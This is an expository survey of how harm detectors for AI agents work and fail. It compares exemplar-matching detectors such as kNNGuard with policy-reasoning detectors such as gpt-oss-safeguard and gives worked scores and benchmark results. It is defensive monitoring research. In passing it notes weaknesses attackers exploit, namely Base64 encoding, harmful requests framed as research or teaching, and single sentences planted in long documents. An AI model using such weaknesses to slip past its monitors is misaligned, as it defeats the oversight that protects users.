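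How much matching interferes with applying a rule therefore varies a great deal. When the rule was strict and the features were clearly drawn, matching slowed responses by about a tenth of a second and caused very few errors. With distinctive animals and a looser rule, it often led to wrong answers. Harm policies are probably closer to the looser rule, because someone has to decide what counts as "sensitive" or "outside the company" before applying the rule, and remembered cases can influence that decision.

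### One system or two

Many theorists responded to such results with models that include both rules and exemplars. RULEX (Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley, 1994) describes a learner who looks for a simple rule that works most of the time and memorizes the exceptions. COVIS (Ashby, Alfonso-Reese and colleagues, 1998) has a verbal system, which tests rules that people can put into words, and an implicit system, which learns gradually from feedback. The two systems compete, and the verbal system has the advantage at first.

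ATRIUM (Erickson and Kruschke, 1998) combines a rule module with the exemplar network ALCOVE, and a gate learns which of the two to use for which cases. Its main support comes from a test of extrapolation. People learned to classify rectangles by a rule about one dimension, with a few exceptions, and then classified new rectangles outside the training range. For some of these, the nearest training example was an exception. ALCOVE predicts that people will tend to classify those rectangles like the exception, but they mostly followed the rule.

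The same difference could matter for an agent that makes payments. Suppose payments over $1,000 need approval, and the detector has stored unapproved payments of $1,100, $1,300 and $1,500 as harmful. It has also stored payments of $300 and $700 as harmless, along with one exception to the rule, a $1,900 payment to a regular supplier. The agent now receives a request to pay $5,000 without approval. If the amount is the only feature and c = 6 per thousand dollars, the exception is the nearest case and P(harmful) is 0.11. For $50,000 it is still 0.11, because raising the amount further reduces all the similarities by the same factor. A detector that applied the rule would stop both payments.

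Nosofsky and Johansen (2000), in *Exemplar-based accounts of "multiple-system" phenomena in perceptual categorization*, replied that a single exemplar system can explain many such findings if attention and sensitivity change with the task. Giving each stored case its own sensitivity also brings exemplar models closer to people's rule-like extrapolation. If the $1,900 exception has a sensitivity (c) of 20, it affects only payments very close to $1,900, and P(harmful) for the $5,000 payment rises to 0.99. The detector would then need a way to learn that this case is an exception.

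Experiments with distraction also provide evidence for two systems. People needed 350% more trials to learn simple, one-feature categories when they also had to do a task that used working memory, but the extra task did not significantly affect their learning of complex categories. Nosofsky and Kruschke replied that ALCOVE can produce this pattern if the extra task disrupts learning which features to attend to. Ashby and Ell tested ALCOVE in response to that defence.

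Two-system models also have difficulties, because nearly all of them assume that people learn to avoid whichever route leads to mistakes. Brumby and Hahn (2017), in *Ignore Similarity If You Can*, tested one such model on the experiments with strict rules. Without feedback, the model came close to people's errors and their speed difference (46 milliseconds, against 62 in people) when it used exemplars on 10% of trials. With feedback, it learned to avoid exemplars, and its speed difference shrank to 34 milliseconds, compared with 114 in people. Similarity seems to influence people even when they have good reason to ignore it.

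The dispute has lasted partly because rule and exemplar theories are both broad families, as Hahn and Chater (1998) point out. They distinguish the two by how a person matches stored information to a new item. A rule applies only when all its conditions are met, whereas similarity allows a partial match. But an exemplar model that puts all its attention weight on the features in a rule will give the same answers as the rule. Correct verdicts on familiar cases therefore can't show which method a detector uses, and a tester has to choose new cases on which the two methods disagree.

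### Telling the strategies apart in neural networks

*Distinguishing Rule- and Exemplar-Based Generalization in Learning Systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) tests whether a network generalizes by rule or by exemplar. It compares how the network treats the same new case after training on each of two sets, one of which contains an extra kind of example. The extra examples obey the rule, so they should not change how a learner that has found the rule treats the new case.

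Suppose the office agent's rule is that data may not leave the company. The detector has learned one harmless example, customer data sent inside the company, and one harmful example, customer data sent outside it. The test case is payroll data sent outside. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, the test case has a similarity of 0.2 to the harmful example and 0.04 to the harmless one, so exemplar matching gives P(harmful) = 0.2 / 0.24 = 0.83. Adding a second harmless example, payroll data sent inside the company, raises the harmless total to 0.24 and lowers P(harmful) to 0.2 / 0.44 = 0.45. The size of this drop measures how much the detector relies on exemplars.

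A separate condition measures a network's bias toward one feature over another. The two features always agree during training and disagree at test, so the network's answer shows which one it learned to use. Dasgupta and colleagues found that standard neural networks had strong feature biases and also generalized like exemplar models.

Each measurement suggests a different fix. If a detector relies more on topic than on destination, it needs training cases in which topic and destination suggest different labels. A detector that has learned about destinations may still allow the payroll transfer because its payroll examples are all harmless, so it needs harmful ones. However, the tester must be able to change the training set or reference bank, which outsiders can't do with a closed model.

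In *Transformers Generalize Differently from Information Stored in Context vs in Weights* (2022), Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues applied a similar test to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and its context is the text it receives with each request. In small transformers trained on artificial data, information in the weights led to more rule-like generalization, and examples in the context led to mostly exemplar-like generalization. But models trained on natural language generalized from examples in the context in a markedly rule-like way, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. Chan and colleagues suspected that it came from language itself, which has many regularities that depend on only a few features. Small transformers that they trained on artificial data with that structure also became more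 rule-like.

This result suggests that a detector built on a large language model may extract a rule from the labelled examples in its prompt, rather than compare each new request with them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) later reported similar evidence in *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*. They found that models often drew more flexible inferences from information in the context than from the same information learned through further training. Their tests used facts and simple deductions, such as reversing a relation, so they bear only indirectly on judging harm.

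A policy-reasoning detector has a written rule, but none of these network experiments gives the model one. Allen and Brooks's design is a better guide for testing such a detector. A tester could place a few labelled examples under a policy and write new requests to which the policy applies equally clearly. Half the requests would resemble an example with the same correct label, and half would resemble an example with the opposite label. If the detector made more errors on the second half, the examples would probably be influencing its verdicts. The tester could check this by removing the examples and running the same requests again. Any difference in errors that remained would have to come from something else, such as similar cases in the model's training data.

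## Detectors that compare requests with stored examples

Nearest-neighbour detectors apply exemplar matching to hundreds or thousands of features from a language model. Nobody chose these features for their relevance to harm.

### How kNNGuard scores a request

*kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) describes a detector of this kind that needs no training. Its builder collects 50 prompts that the application should allow and 50 that it should reject, runs each through an ordinary language model and saves the hidden states. These 100 labelled cases form the reference bank.

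The program puts a short instruction in front of each new request, telling the model to classify it as on-topic or off-topic. The stored prompts had the same instruction. The program then compares the last token's hidden states at nine evenly spaced layers with the bank, without waiting for the model's answer. Ronchetti (2026) sets out the calculation in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*.

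At each layer, the program rescales every entry of the hidden state by the bank's mean and standard deviation for that entry, so that entries with large values don't dominate. It then scales the whole list to length 1. The distance d to a stored case is 1 minus the cosine. The 13 closest cases vote, each with a weight of 1/d, and the layer's score is the harmful cases' share of the total:

s = (sum of 1/d over the harmful neighbours) / (sum of 1/d over all 13 neighbours)

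Suppose only three cases counted toward the score, a harmful one at a distance of 0.2 and harmless ones at 0.4 and 0.5. Their weights would be 5, 2.5 and 2, and the score would be 5 / 9.5 = 0.53, so the close harmful case would narrowly outweigh the two harmless cases further away.

The program gives more weight to layers that better separate harmful cases from harmless ones. For each layer, it divides the squared distance between the average harmful case and the average harmless case by the spread of the cases around those averages. The result, the Fisher ratio J, is high when the two groups are compact and far apart. A layer's weight is exp(J) divided by the sum of exp(J) over all nine layers. With just two layers, and ratios of 0.5 and 1.5, the weights would be 0.27 and 0.73. If a request's scores at those layers were 0.53 and 0.80, the combined score would be 0.73.

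A separate vote uses sentence embeddings. A small model called MiniLM turns the request, without the instruction, into 384 numbers, and the nearest stored embeddings vote by the same formula. The program treats the distance of each of the two scores from 0.5 as its confidence. If the confidences differ by more than 0.1, the program uses only the score with the higher confidence. Otherwise it averages the two scores, weighting each by its confidence.

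With a hidden-state score of 0.73 and an embedding score of 0.40, the confidences are 0.23 and 0.10, so the detector uses the hidden-state score of 0.73 as the final score. If the embedding score were 0.35, the difference in confidence would shrink from 0.13 to 0.08, and the detector would use the weighted average, 0.58. The detector blocks requests that score above a threshold, so at a threshold of 0.6, lowering the embedding score by 0.05 would cause it to allow a request it would otherwise block.

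### kNNGuard as an exemplar model

Nearly every step has a counterpart in the generalized context model.

| Part | Generalized context model | kNNGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The researcher's choice | Hidden states and embeddings |
| Attention | A weight for each feature | A weight for each layer |
| Similarity | exp(−c · distance) | 1 / distance |
| Cases that count | All stored cases | The 13 nearest |
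| Output | Category's share of total similarity | Harmful cases' share of total weight |

kNNGuard's attention weights are much coarser. It can weight one layer more heavily than another, but it can't weight a single property within a layer, such as where a file is going. Unlike ALCOVE, it doesn't learn from its mistakes, because the layer weights change only when somebody changes the bank.

The similarity formula uses 1/d, which grows without limit as the distance d to a stored case approaches zero. A request that repeats the stored theft word for word therefore scores almost exactly 1, whatever the other 12 neighbours are. In the authorised variant of the office request, the employee's contract allows the transfer, but the request would still receive the most confident "harmful" verdict possible.

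Like the psychological model, kNNGuard uses a ratio, so doubling all the distances leaves the score unchanged. It can therefore give a confident answer about a request that resembles nothing in the bank. *Trust the Typical* (2026) avoids this by modelling only acceptable prompts and flagging any prompt that lies far from them. That should catch some unfamiliar attacks, but it may also flag unusual requests that are harmless.

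kNNGuard is less of a pure exemplar matcher than its formulas suggest, because it puts an instruction to classify in front of each request. By the last token, the model has processed both the instruction and the request, so the hidden state may already contain part of a judgment. The stored cases would then serve mainly to extract that judgment.

### Topics are easier than harms

*kNNGuard* (2026) is an article from Mindgard, the security company that developed the detector with Lancaster University. It gives results for six domains. Three cover specific topics: code instructions, code outputs and medical prompts. The others are general safety, jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model drop its safety rules) and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads). None of these domains tests whether a detector can judge an agent's tool calls.

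Across the six domains, kNNGuard averaged an F1 of 87.4% and took about 47 milliseconds per prompt. Llama Nemotron Topic Guard V1, a language model fine-tuned to keep chatbots on topic, averaged 82.7% and took 126 milliseconds. Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, fine-tuned to detect unsafe content, averaged 79.2% on the safety domains and took 455 milliseconds. The false-positive rate and the miss rate added up to 26.3% for kNNGuard, 44.2% for Topic Guard and 35.9% for Safety Guard.

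kNNGuard did much better on the three topical domains, where its F1 was 99.1%, 99.3% and 95.3% and its false-positive rates were at most 0.9%. If 87.4% is a plain mean of the six F1 scores, the other three domains averaged only about 77%. By the same reasoning, their average false-positive and miss rates added up to roughly 50%. Mindgard cautions that results from different sets of domains are not fully comparable, but on these figures kNNGuard was no better than Safety Guard at detecting harm, and its overall lead seems to come from recognizing topics.

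A likely reason is that prompts on one topic resemble one another, while harmful prompts often don't. *HoloAegis* (2026), which tests another training-free detector with a stored bank, found that the detector separated categories better when the members of each were more alike. Coding questions form a natural cluster, but jailbreaks are more like Barsalou's goal-based categories, since one may be a story and another a string of code.

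kNNGuard's clearest advantage is that its owner can change it quickly. Building its bank of 100 prompts took 7.95 seconds, while fine-tuning the same base model took 6.97 hours. The small bank makes this comparison favorable to kNNGuard, but building a bank from 13,854 prompts still took only 6.89 minutes, about 60 times faster than fine-tuning. These times don't include labelling the prompts. Class-RAG, a classifier that retrieves labelled examples, can also be updated for new kinds of harm by editing its stored examples.

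### What happens with long prompts

An agent's input is often long because it includes emails, files and web pages. Ronchetti tested kNNGuard on inputs of different lengths with two small language models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it. One task was to detect harmful prompts from the Aegis 2.0 dataset. The other, from the HaluBench benchmark, was to judge whether a passage supports an answer. The reference bank held only short examples, of up to 256 tokens. The test inputs were short, medium (257 to 1,000 tokens) or long (up to about 6,500 tokens).

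On harmful prompts, the AUROC of the hidden-state score, averaged over the two models, fell from 0.742 for short prompts to 0.682 for medium ones and 0.554 for long ones, which is close to chance. The simpler embedding score did much better on long prompts, at 0.785. It also did better than the full detector, which fuses the two scores and reached 0.721.

Ronchetti proposes two causes for the fall. The hidden state of the last token changes as a prompt gets longer, so a long prompt lands in a different region from every stored case. A single hidden state may also be too small to summarize thousands of tokens, and one harmful passage can get lost in it. Ronchetti tried several remedies that required no training. The table gives the AUROC of each score on long harmful prompts.

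| Set-up | Hidden states | Embeddings | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of short examples | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| Bank of short and long examples mixed | 0.672 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| Separate bank of long examples | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| Separate bank, longer-reading embedding model | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| The same, with window pooling | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

Window pooling takes a hidden state at every 256th token, scores each against the bank and averages the two highest scores. For embeddings, it splits the prompt into overlapping pieces of about 256 tokens and scores each piece. This prevents averaging over the whole prompt from hiding a harmful passage, and it raised the result for hidden states from 0.722 to 0.828.

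The embedding results complicate the case for hidden states. With a bank of long examples, MiniLM scored 0.894, above every hidden-state result in the table, even though it reads only the first 256 tokens of any text. Those tokens were enough because the harmful topic ran through the whole of most prompts. Embeddings of the first, middle or last 256 tokens alone gave AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.88. A detector that reads only the opening would probably fail when an agent reads a long, ordinary document with one planted sentence.

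The rise from 0.785 to 0.894 is also hard to attribute to length, because MiniLM cut the long prompts to 256 tokens whichever bank it used. The long examples may have helped partly because they were closer in style or subject to the long test prompts.

### Judging whether an answer fits a passage

On HaluBench, the embedding score stayed between 0.46 and 0.56 at every length, even on short inputs that MiniLM could process in full, while the hidden-state score reached 0.994 on short inputs. An embedding mostly captures a text's topic, which is the same for correct and wrong answers to a question. The hidden states came from a language model that had processed the answer together with the passage and an instruction to check it.

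This is the best evidence in the audit that the representation matters more than the voting rule, because the bank and the formula were the same and only the representation differed. It also shows that a nearest-neighbour detector can pick up a relation between two parts of a text if the model has already computed that relation. The fit between a tool call and the user's request is also a relation, but nobody has tested whether kNNGuard can detect it.

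The hidden-state score fell to 0.710 and then to 0.556 as inputs got longer, but the source of the data changed along with the length. The short bank came from the HaluEval dataset, and the long bank from RAGTruth and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. The short test inputs probably came largely from HaluEval too, so the score of 0.994 may partly reflect how that dataset's wrong answers were written.

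The audit's cosine measurements fit a change of source at least as well as a change of length. Ronchetti measured the cosine between the average supported example in the short bank and the average supported test input. For Qwen it was 0.84 on short inputs, 0.18 on medium ones and 0.26 on long ones. Gemma's cosine was also lowest on medium inputs. If length alone moved the hidden states, the cosine should have been lowest on long inputs.

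On medium inputs, the bank of long examples scored 0.649, the short bank 0.710, and a mixed bank 0.853. Ronchetti attributes this to medium inputs straddling the lengths of the two banks. But the mixed bank was also the only one with examples from all three sources, which could also explain its higher score. Adding harmless filler to the same short inputs would separate the two explanations.

On long inputs, the separate bank raised the hidden-state score only from 0.556 to 0.607, and window pooling then lowered it to 0.562. The answer to be checked comes at the end of each input, so most windows end before the model reaches it. An agent's proposed action also comes after the material that led to it, so pooling would need care there too.

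### Learning a boundary instead of keeping cases

A builder can also use labelled examples to train a classifier and then discard them. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, trained seven kinds of classifier on the same 384-number sentence embeddings. The simplest, logistic regression, learns a weight for each number and a constant:

p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

After training, the detector consists of 385 learned numbers that define a flat boundary through the space of embeddings, with harmful requests on one side. Unlike kNNGuard, it weights each entry of an embedding individually, so it can learn that some entries matter for harm and others don't. However, nobody can trace a verdict to particular stored cases, and changing the policy requires retraining.

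One of the seven classifiers was a nearest-neighbour vote among the five closest training examples, so the study compares the two approaches on equal terms. The vote had an AUROC of 0.969, compared with 0.984 for logistic regression and 0.990 for the best classifier, which combines many small decision trees. Recall differed more, at 86.0% for the vote and 95.9% for the best classifier. However, all seven used a threshold of 0.25, which is strict for the vote because at least two of the five equally weighted neighbours must be harmful. The vote also had the highest precision, 96.3%, so a lower threshold would probably have closed some of the recall gap.

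Changing the decision rule therefore moved AUROC by about 0.02, whereas changing the representation on HaluBench moved it by almost 0.5. The tasks differ, so this is only a rough comparison of how much each choice matters.

The high scores call for some caution because all the harmless prompts, in both training and testing, came from one dataset, AlpacaEval. A classifier could therefore do well by learning what AlpacaEval prompts look like. The speed advantage is less in doubt: computing the embedding took 35 milliseconds and the fastest classifiers added two or three, compared with 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, a language model trained as a safety classifier. That speed would suit a first screen in front of a slower detector.

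The best classifier caught all 60 attack prompts with meaningless characters added at the end, but it caught none of the 60 that presented the request as something harmless, such as research or teaching, until Ahmed and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.03. They report that this caused no false alarms, because no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027. This is hard to reconcile with the classifier's precision of 95.2% at a threshold of 0.25, which implies that some harmless prompts scored above 0.25.

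The choice of examples can matter more than the choice of classifier. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes that check an agent's hidden states for planted instructions. In the usual test, a classifier that used only text lengths and the position in the conversation reached an AUROC of 0.91–0.98. The probes had picked up similar cues. When the researchers removed the planted text from a conversation, the probes raised a false alarm at the same point in a median of 80% of cases.

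Replacing the probe with a better-regularized classifier, trained on the same data, lowered this figure to 59%. Adding matched harmless cases, including look-alikes, to the training data lowered it to 17%. But in applications that the training data didn't cover, the retrained probe flagged 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the original. A reference bank has the same weakness if its harmful and harmless examples differ in length or format, since nearness will then partly reflect those differences.

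### What unlimited examples could achieve

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart worked out in 1967 how far a larger bank of stored examples can reduce a detector's errors. Let η be the probability that a request with a given representation is harmful. The best possible detector picks the more likely label and is wrong with probability r, the smaller of η and 1 − η. The average of r over all requests is R, the lowest error rate that any detector can reach using these representations.

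Now suppose the detector copies the label of the single nearest exemplar. With unlimited exemplars, the nearest one has practically the same representation as the request, so its label is harmful with the same probability η. The detector is wrong when the two labels differ:

η(1 − η) + (1 − η)η = 2η(1 − η) = 2r(1 − r)

Averaging over requests gives 2R(1 − R) minus twice the variance of r, so the error is at most 2R(1 − R). If R is 0.10, copying the nearest label is wrong at most 18% of the time, and if R is zero it is never wrong. Letting more neighbours vote brings the error closer to R, but adding neighbours or exemplars cannot reduce it below R.

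If 30% of the people who send the exact words of the office request are authorised, a detector that sees only the words does best by always flagging them, and it is wrong 30% of the time. A detector that copies the label of the nearest stored example is wrong 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. A million more correctly labelled copies of the request would change neither figure. If the detector also records whether the sender is authorised, and that alone determines whether the request is harmful, both error rates fall to zero.

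Cover and Hart's result assumes that new requests come from the same source as the stored ones. Attackers can violate that assumption by writing requests unlike any stored example, so the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for a deployed detector. The lower limit is more robust because it follows from the information the representation leaves out.

Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues (2020), in *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations*, extended this analysis to detectors that work on embeddings. Converting a text into an embedding can never lower R, and it raises R if it merges cases that need different labels. (Replacing a number by its absolute value does this when positive and negative numbers belong to different classes.) They prove that the error above the best achievable from the original data is at most of the order of

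1/√k + L(k/n)^(1/d) + E^(1/4)

Here k is the number of neighbours, n the number of exemplars and d the number of entries in the embedding. L measures how abruptly the chance of harm changes from one point to the next. E measures the error that remains in estimating that chance from the embedding, no matter how many exemplars there are.

The middle term shrinks slowly as the bank grows. If embeddings have 10 entries, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many exemplars, and if they have 384, no bank could be large enough. This is a worst case, and real embeddings vary in far fewer ways than they have entries. It still explains why a detector can fail even though its features contain the information needed to tell a theft from its look-alike. If the embeddings of the two are very close together, a bank of 100 cases is unlikely to tell them apart.

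For the same reason, Ronchetti's near-chance results for embeddings don't prove that embeddings contain no information about whether an answer fits its passage. A classifier trained on thousands of examples might find information that a vote among 100 cases misses. Rimanic and colleagues found that logistic regression did about equally well on some embeddings whose nearest-neighbour accuracy differed noticeably.

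The model computed the hidden states in that test from the text, so they contained no information that the text lacked. The model rearranged the information so that cases with the same label ended up close together. Reflex-Guard provides a much simpler example of making information usable without adding any. When attackers encoded harmful prompts in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, the detector caught 7% of them. Once the program decoded the text before embedding it, the detector caught all 100.

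In practice, extra examples can soon stop improving a detector. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tests a detector that fits a single direction in a model's hidden states to pairs of examples. Its AUROC was 0.888 with two pairs, 0.939 with ten and 0.947 with 20, and then levelled off. The AUROC was still 0.771 after the researchers removed what wording, sentiment, length and entropy could explain, so the hidden states held more than surface features. But the directions fitted for 20 different domains were largely the same, and one general direction did as well as a separate one for each domain. The hidden states seem to encode whether a text sounds like a violation, with little detail about which rule it breaks.

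## Detectors that reason from a written policy

A policy-reasoning detector is a language model that receives a written policy with each case and reasons from that policy to a verdict. Its owner can change what it flags by editing a sentence of the policy, and the detector can name the rule that a request breaks. In tests, though, these detectors often misapply the rules they are given, and some return the same verdict even when a rule is reversed.

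### From policy to verdict

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two detectors that reason from a written policy and that anyone can download. They have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), each model takes a policy and the content to classify, then gives a conclusion and the reasoning behind it.

Suppose the office agent's detector has a policy with two rules. Rule 1 bans sending customer data outside the company. Rule 2 makes an exception for data that an employee's contract lets them keep. The agent then receives the reworded theft, "Send the client contacts to my home account before my last day." The detector has to identify the relevant rules, in this case both, and establish that client contacts are customer data and that a home account is outside the company. It then checks the exception and finds no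 mention of a contract. It judges the request harmful under rule 1 and gives these steps as its reasons.

The detector can do this without a stored example of theft. It can allow the look-alike request, even if the wording is similar, because the shared archive is inside the company. It still can't judge the authorised request unless someone gives it the contract.

A sound judgment requires these steps, but nothing forces the model to follow them. OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts.

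A conventional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples but never receives the policy that people followed when they labelled them. OpenAI explains that the classifier has to infer the policy from what the harmful examples share and how they differ from the harmless ones. kNNGuard likewise has to infer the policy from its 100 stored prompts. OpenAI recommends detectors that reason from a written policy when harms are new or changing, or when developers have too few examples to train a good classifier.

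### How gpt-oss-safeguard scores

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests. In one, the model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it labelled the text correctly under all of them. Another used a public moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022, and the third used ToxicChat, a public dataset of real users' messages to a chatbot.

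| Model | All policies correct (%) | 2022 moderation set (F1, %) | ToxicChat (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before safeguard training | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, before safeguard training | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

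Safeguard training raised the larger model's score by 13.8 percentage points on the multi-policy test but by less than 3 points on each public set. Part of the difference probably comes from the multi-policy test's scoring, which requires every label to be correct and so magnifies small improvements. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were five and the results on each were independent, raising accuracy on each from 80% to 86% would raise the share of fully correct answers from 33% to 47%. The public sets also cover familiar harms such as hate and harassment, which a general model can recognize without much help from a policy.

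OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that developers consider training one for more complex risks. One plausible reason is that a large set of labels records many decisions that the written policy leaves open, such as how insulting a message must be to count as harassment.

### SafePyramid

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a detector must list every rule a conversation breaks. It has 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, averaging about 13 turns, in ten domains such as fraud, privacy and academic integrity. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, for a total of 3,000 policies and 61,699 distinct rules.

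At level L0, a policy has about 16 rules, and the detector can judge each one separately. Roughly half are distractors, which are rules on the conversation's topic that nothing in the conversation triggers. Level L1 adds exceptions and conditional rules, raising the average to about 29 rules. An exception, like the contract clause in the office policy, can excuse something that another rule forbids. A conditional rule makes another rule stricter in certain circumstances. For instance, an employee leaving for a competitor might need a manager's signature even for data their contract covers.

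Level L2 has about 33 rules and rewrites the policy using an invented framework, with concepts such as a "Derived Tactical Rendering" that the policy defines. A model has to learn these terms from the policy, so it can't rely on what it already knows about privacy or fraud. A company's internal rules can likewise use terms that no outsider would know.

GPT-5.5 named the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases at L0, 35.3% at L1 and 12.9% at L2. It had the best average on a more lenient measure, but Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly higher on exact matches at L0 (58.1%) and L2 (13.7%). These scores exclude cases a model refused to answer, which were 7.9% of the total for GPT-5.5. Nobody appears to have published SafePyramid scores for the stronger models released since, so current detectors may do better.

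### Why exact matches are so rare

A harmful-or-not label has two possible values, whereas 16 rules allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets of broken rules. The conversations break 5.5 to 6.8 rules on average, depending on the level. A detector that found just one of them would correctly label the conversation harmful but score zero for exact match.

A longer policy gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get every rule right in 52% of cases with 16 rules (0.96¹⁶), 31% with 29 and 26% with 33. GPT-5.5's scores at L0 and L1 are close to the first two figures, so length alone could explain most of the fall between those levels. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the fall to exceptions and conditional rules. At L2 the score is only half the 26% expected from the policy's length, which suggests that unfamiliar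 concepts are also an obstacle.

Average matching, the more lenient measure, is the mean share of cases a model gets right across four levels of tolerance. If a conversation breaks six rules, two of the levels require an exact match and the other two allow one missed rule and one wrongly added rule. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% at L0, 56.8% at L1 and 32.9% at L2. In at least 84.8% of L0 cases, it missed no more than one rule and wrongly added no more than one. For deciding whether to block something, this is much better than one would expect from the 54.0% figure. An exact match matters more to an auditor, or to a user who wants to know what to change.

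Errors in the benchmark's labels also lower the scores. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and other models voted on which rules each conversation broke. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with more than 90% of the results, and Zhang and colleagues removed the disputed cases. Even if only 2% of the remaining labels were wrong, a perfect detector would match every label in just 72% of cases with 16 rules and 51% of cases with 33. Zhang and colleagues did not test people on the task, so nobody knows what score a careful human would get.

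### One rule at a time

Zhang and colleagues also asked some models about one rule at a time, giving them the relevant parts of the policy, and then combined the answers. The table shows average matching in percent.

| Model | Question | L0 | L1 | L2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 70.7 | 56.8 | 32.9 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 64.5 | 69.9 | 32.1 | 55.5 |
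| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 56.8 | 12.1 | 2.1 | 23.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 65.3 | 64.7 | 27.2 | 52.4 |

The change more than doubled gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's average and brought it close to GPT-5.5. The smaller detector could evidently apply most rules individually, but not 30 interacting rules together. With one rule at a time, both models did about as well at L1 as at L0, or better, so exceptions seem to cause little trouble once someone has put them next to the rules they modify. A detector's owner could do this once, when writing the policy. At L2, both models scored below a third even with the same help.

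Extra reasoning also helped mainly on the harder levels, where models have to combine rules, and did little to reduce mistakes on simple rules. When Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high, average matching barely changed at L0 but rose by 5.5 percentage points at L1 and 14.5 at L2. In another test, on 900 cases, they ran Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, which lets a model work through a task in steps and check its results. Matching rose by 1.3 points at L0, 9.4 at L1 and 7.2 at L2.

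### Matching words instead of applying the rule

Those simple mistakes mostly involved decisive rules, which are rules that the conversation contains enough evidence to decide. They often accounted for more than 90% of a model's errors at L0. In a sample of GPT-5.5's failures on such rules, Zhang and colleagues attributed 54% to matching surface cues. The model picked out words in the conversation that were similar to the rule without checking who had said them, whether the speaker was affirming or denying the point, or exactly what the rule covered.

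In one case, the rule banned the chatbot from suggesting that an AI could earn co-authorship of a paper for the amount of text it wrote. When a user asked about this, the chatbot replied that some people might argue for giving credit, but that most academic guidelines rule out an AI as co-author. GPT-5.5 flagged the reply. According to Zhang and colleagues, it overlooked that the chatbot had attributed the argument to other people and then denied it. A strict reader might agree with GPT-5.5, because the chatbot did pass on the argument, so some of these failures may be disagreements about a vague rule.

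In a clearer case, the rule banned giving exact deletion deadlines for biometric data, and the chatbot had said only that one might "perhaps" delete the data after the event. GPT-5.5 treated this as a violation, as if the rule did not say "exact". Dropped qualifiers like this explained 58% of the sampled errors on distractors.

Errors in applying exceptions had a similar cause. One exception required the user to be asking exclusively about the ethics of balancing religious freedom against child welfare. The user asked about that in one turn but asked for detailed moderation criteria in others, and GPT-5.5 applied the exception because of the one turn. Applying an exception whose conditions weren't met was the most common cause of the sampled exception errors, at 43%.

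The unfamiliar framework led GPT-5.5 to make more errors with conditional rules. The correct answer lists the rule that a conditional rule tightens, not the conditional rule itself. GPT-5.5 wrongly listed conditional rules in 2% of cases at L1 and 26% at L2, even though the rules had the same form at both levels.

An office detector could make the same kind of mistake with the request "Tell Sam we can't send the customer list to personal accounts." The request contains nearly every word of the ban on sending customer data outside the company, but carrying it out would help enforce the ban.

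People in Allen and Brooks's experiment made comparable errors when they knew the rule but judged a new animal by its likeness to one they remembered. GPT-5.5 instead responded to a likeness between the conversation and the rule's wording. In both cases, superficial likeness affected the answer even though the rule was available and easy to state.

*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment closer to the human one. Thirteen open-weight models worked as agents through queues of ten items, such as files to delete. The seventh item was off limits, for instance because of a legal hold, and the third either resembled it or was an ordinary item. As the title indicates, handling a similar case correctly could lead an agent to break the rule later. However, the instructions never stated the rule, so the experiment is weaker evidence about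 detectors given a written policy.

### When the reasons do not support the verdict

A detector can also apply the policy correctly in its reasoning and then give the wrong verdict. It might note that the customer list is going to a private account without permission, and then label the request harmless. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) calls this under-enforcement. In over-enforcement, the reasoning supports allowing the request but the detector labels it harmful.

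To measure such mismatches, they had a language model give each answer two scores from 1 to 10. Policy grounding, S_pg, is how correctly the reasoning applies the policy. Decision entailment, S_de, is how well the verdict follows from the reasoning. The overall consistency score is a weighted average:

S = λ · S_pg + (1 − λ) · S_de

With equal weights, an answer that scored 9 for grounding and 2 for entailment would get 5.5. An answer with good reasoning can therefore get a middling score despite a flat contradiction, so it is better to look at the two parts separately.

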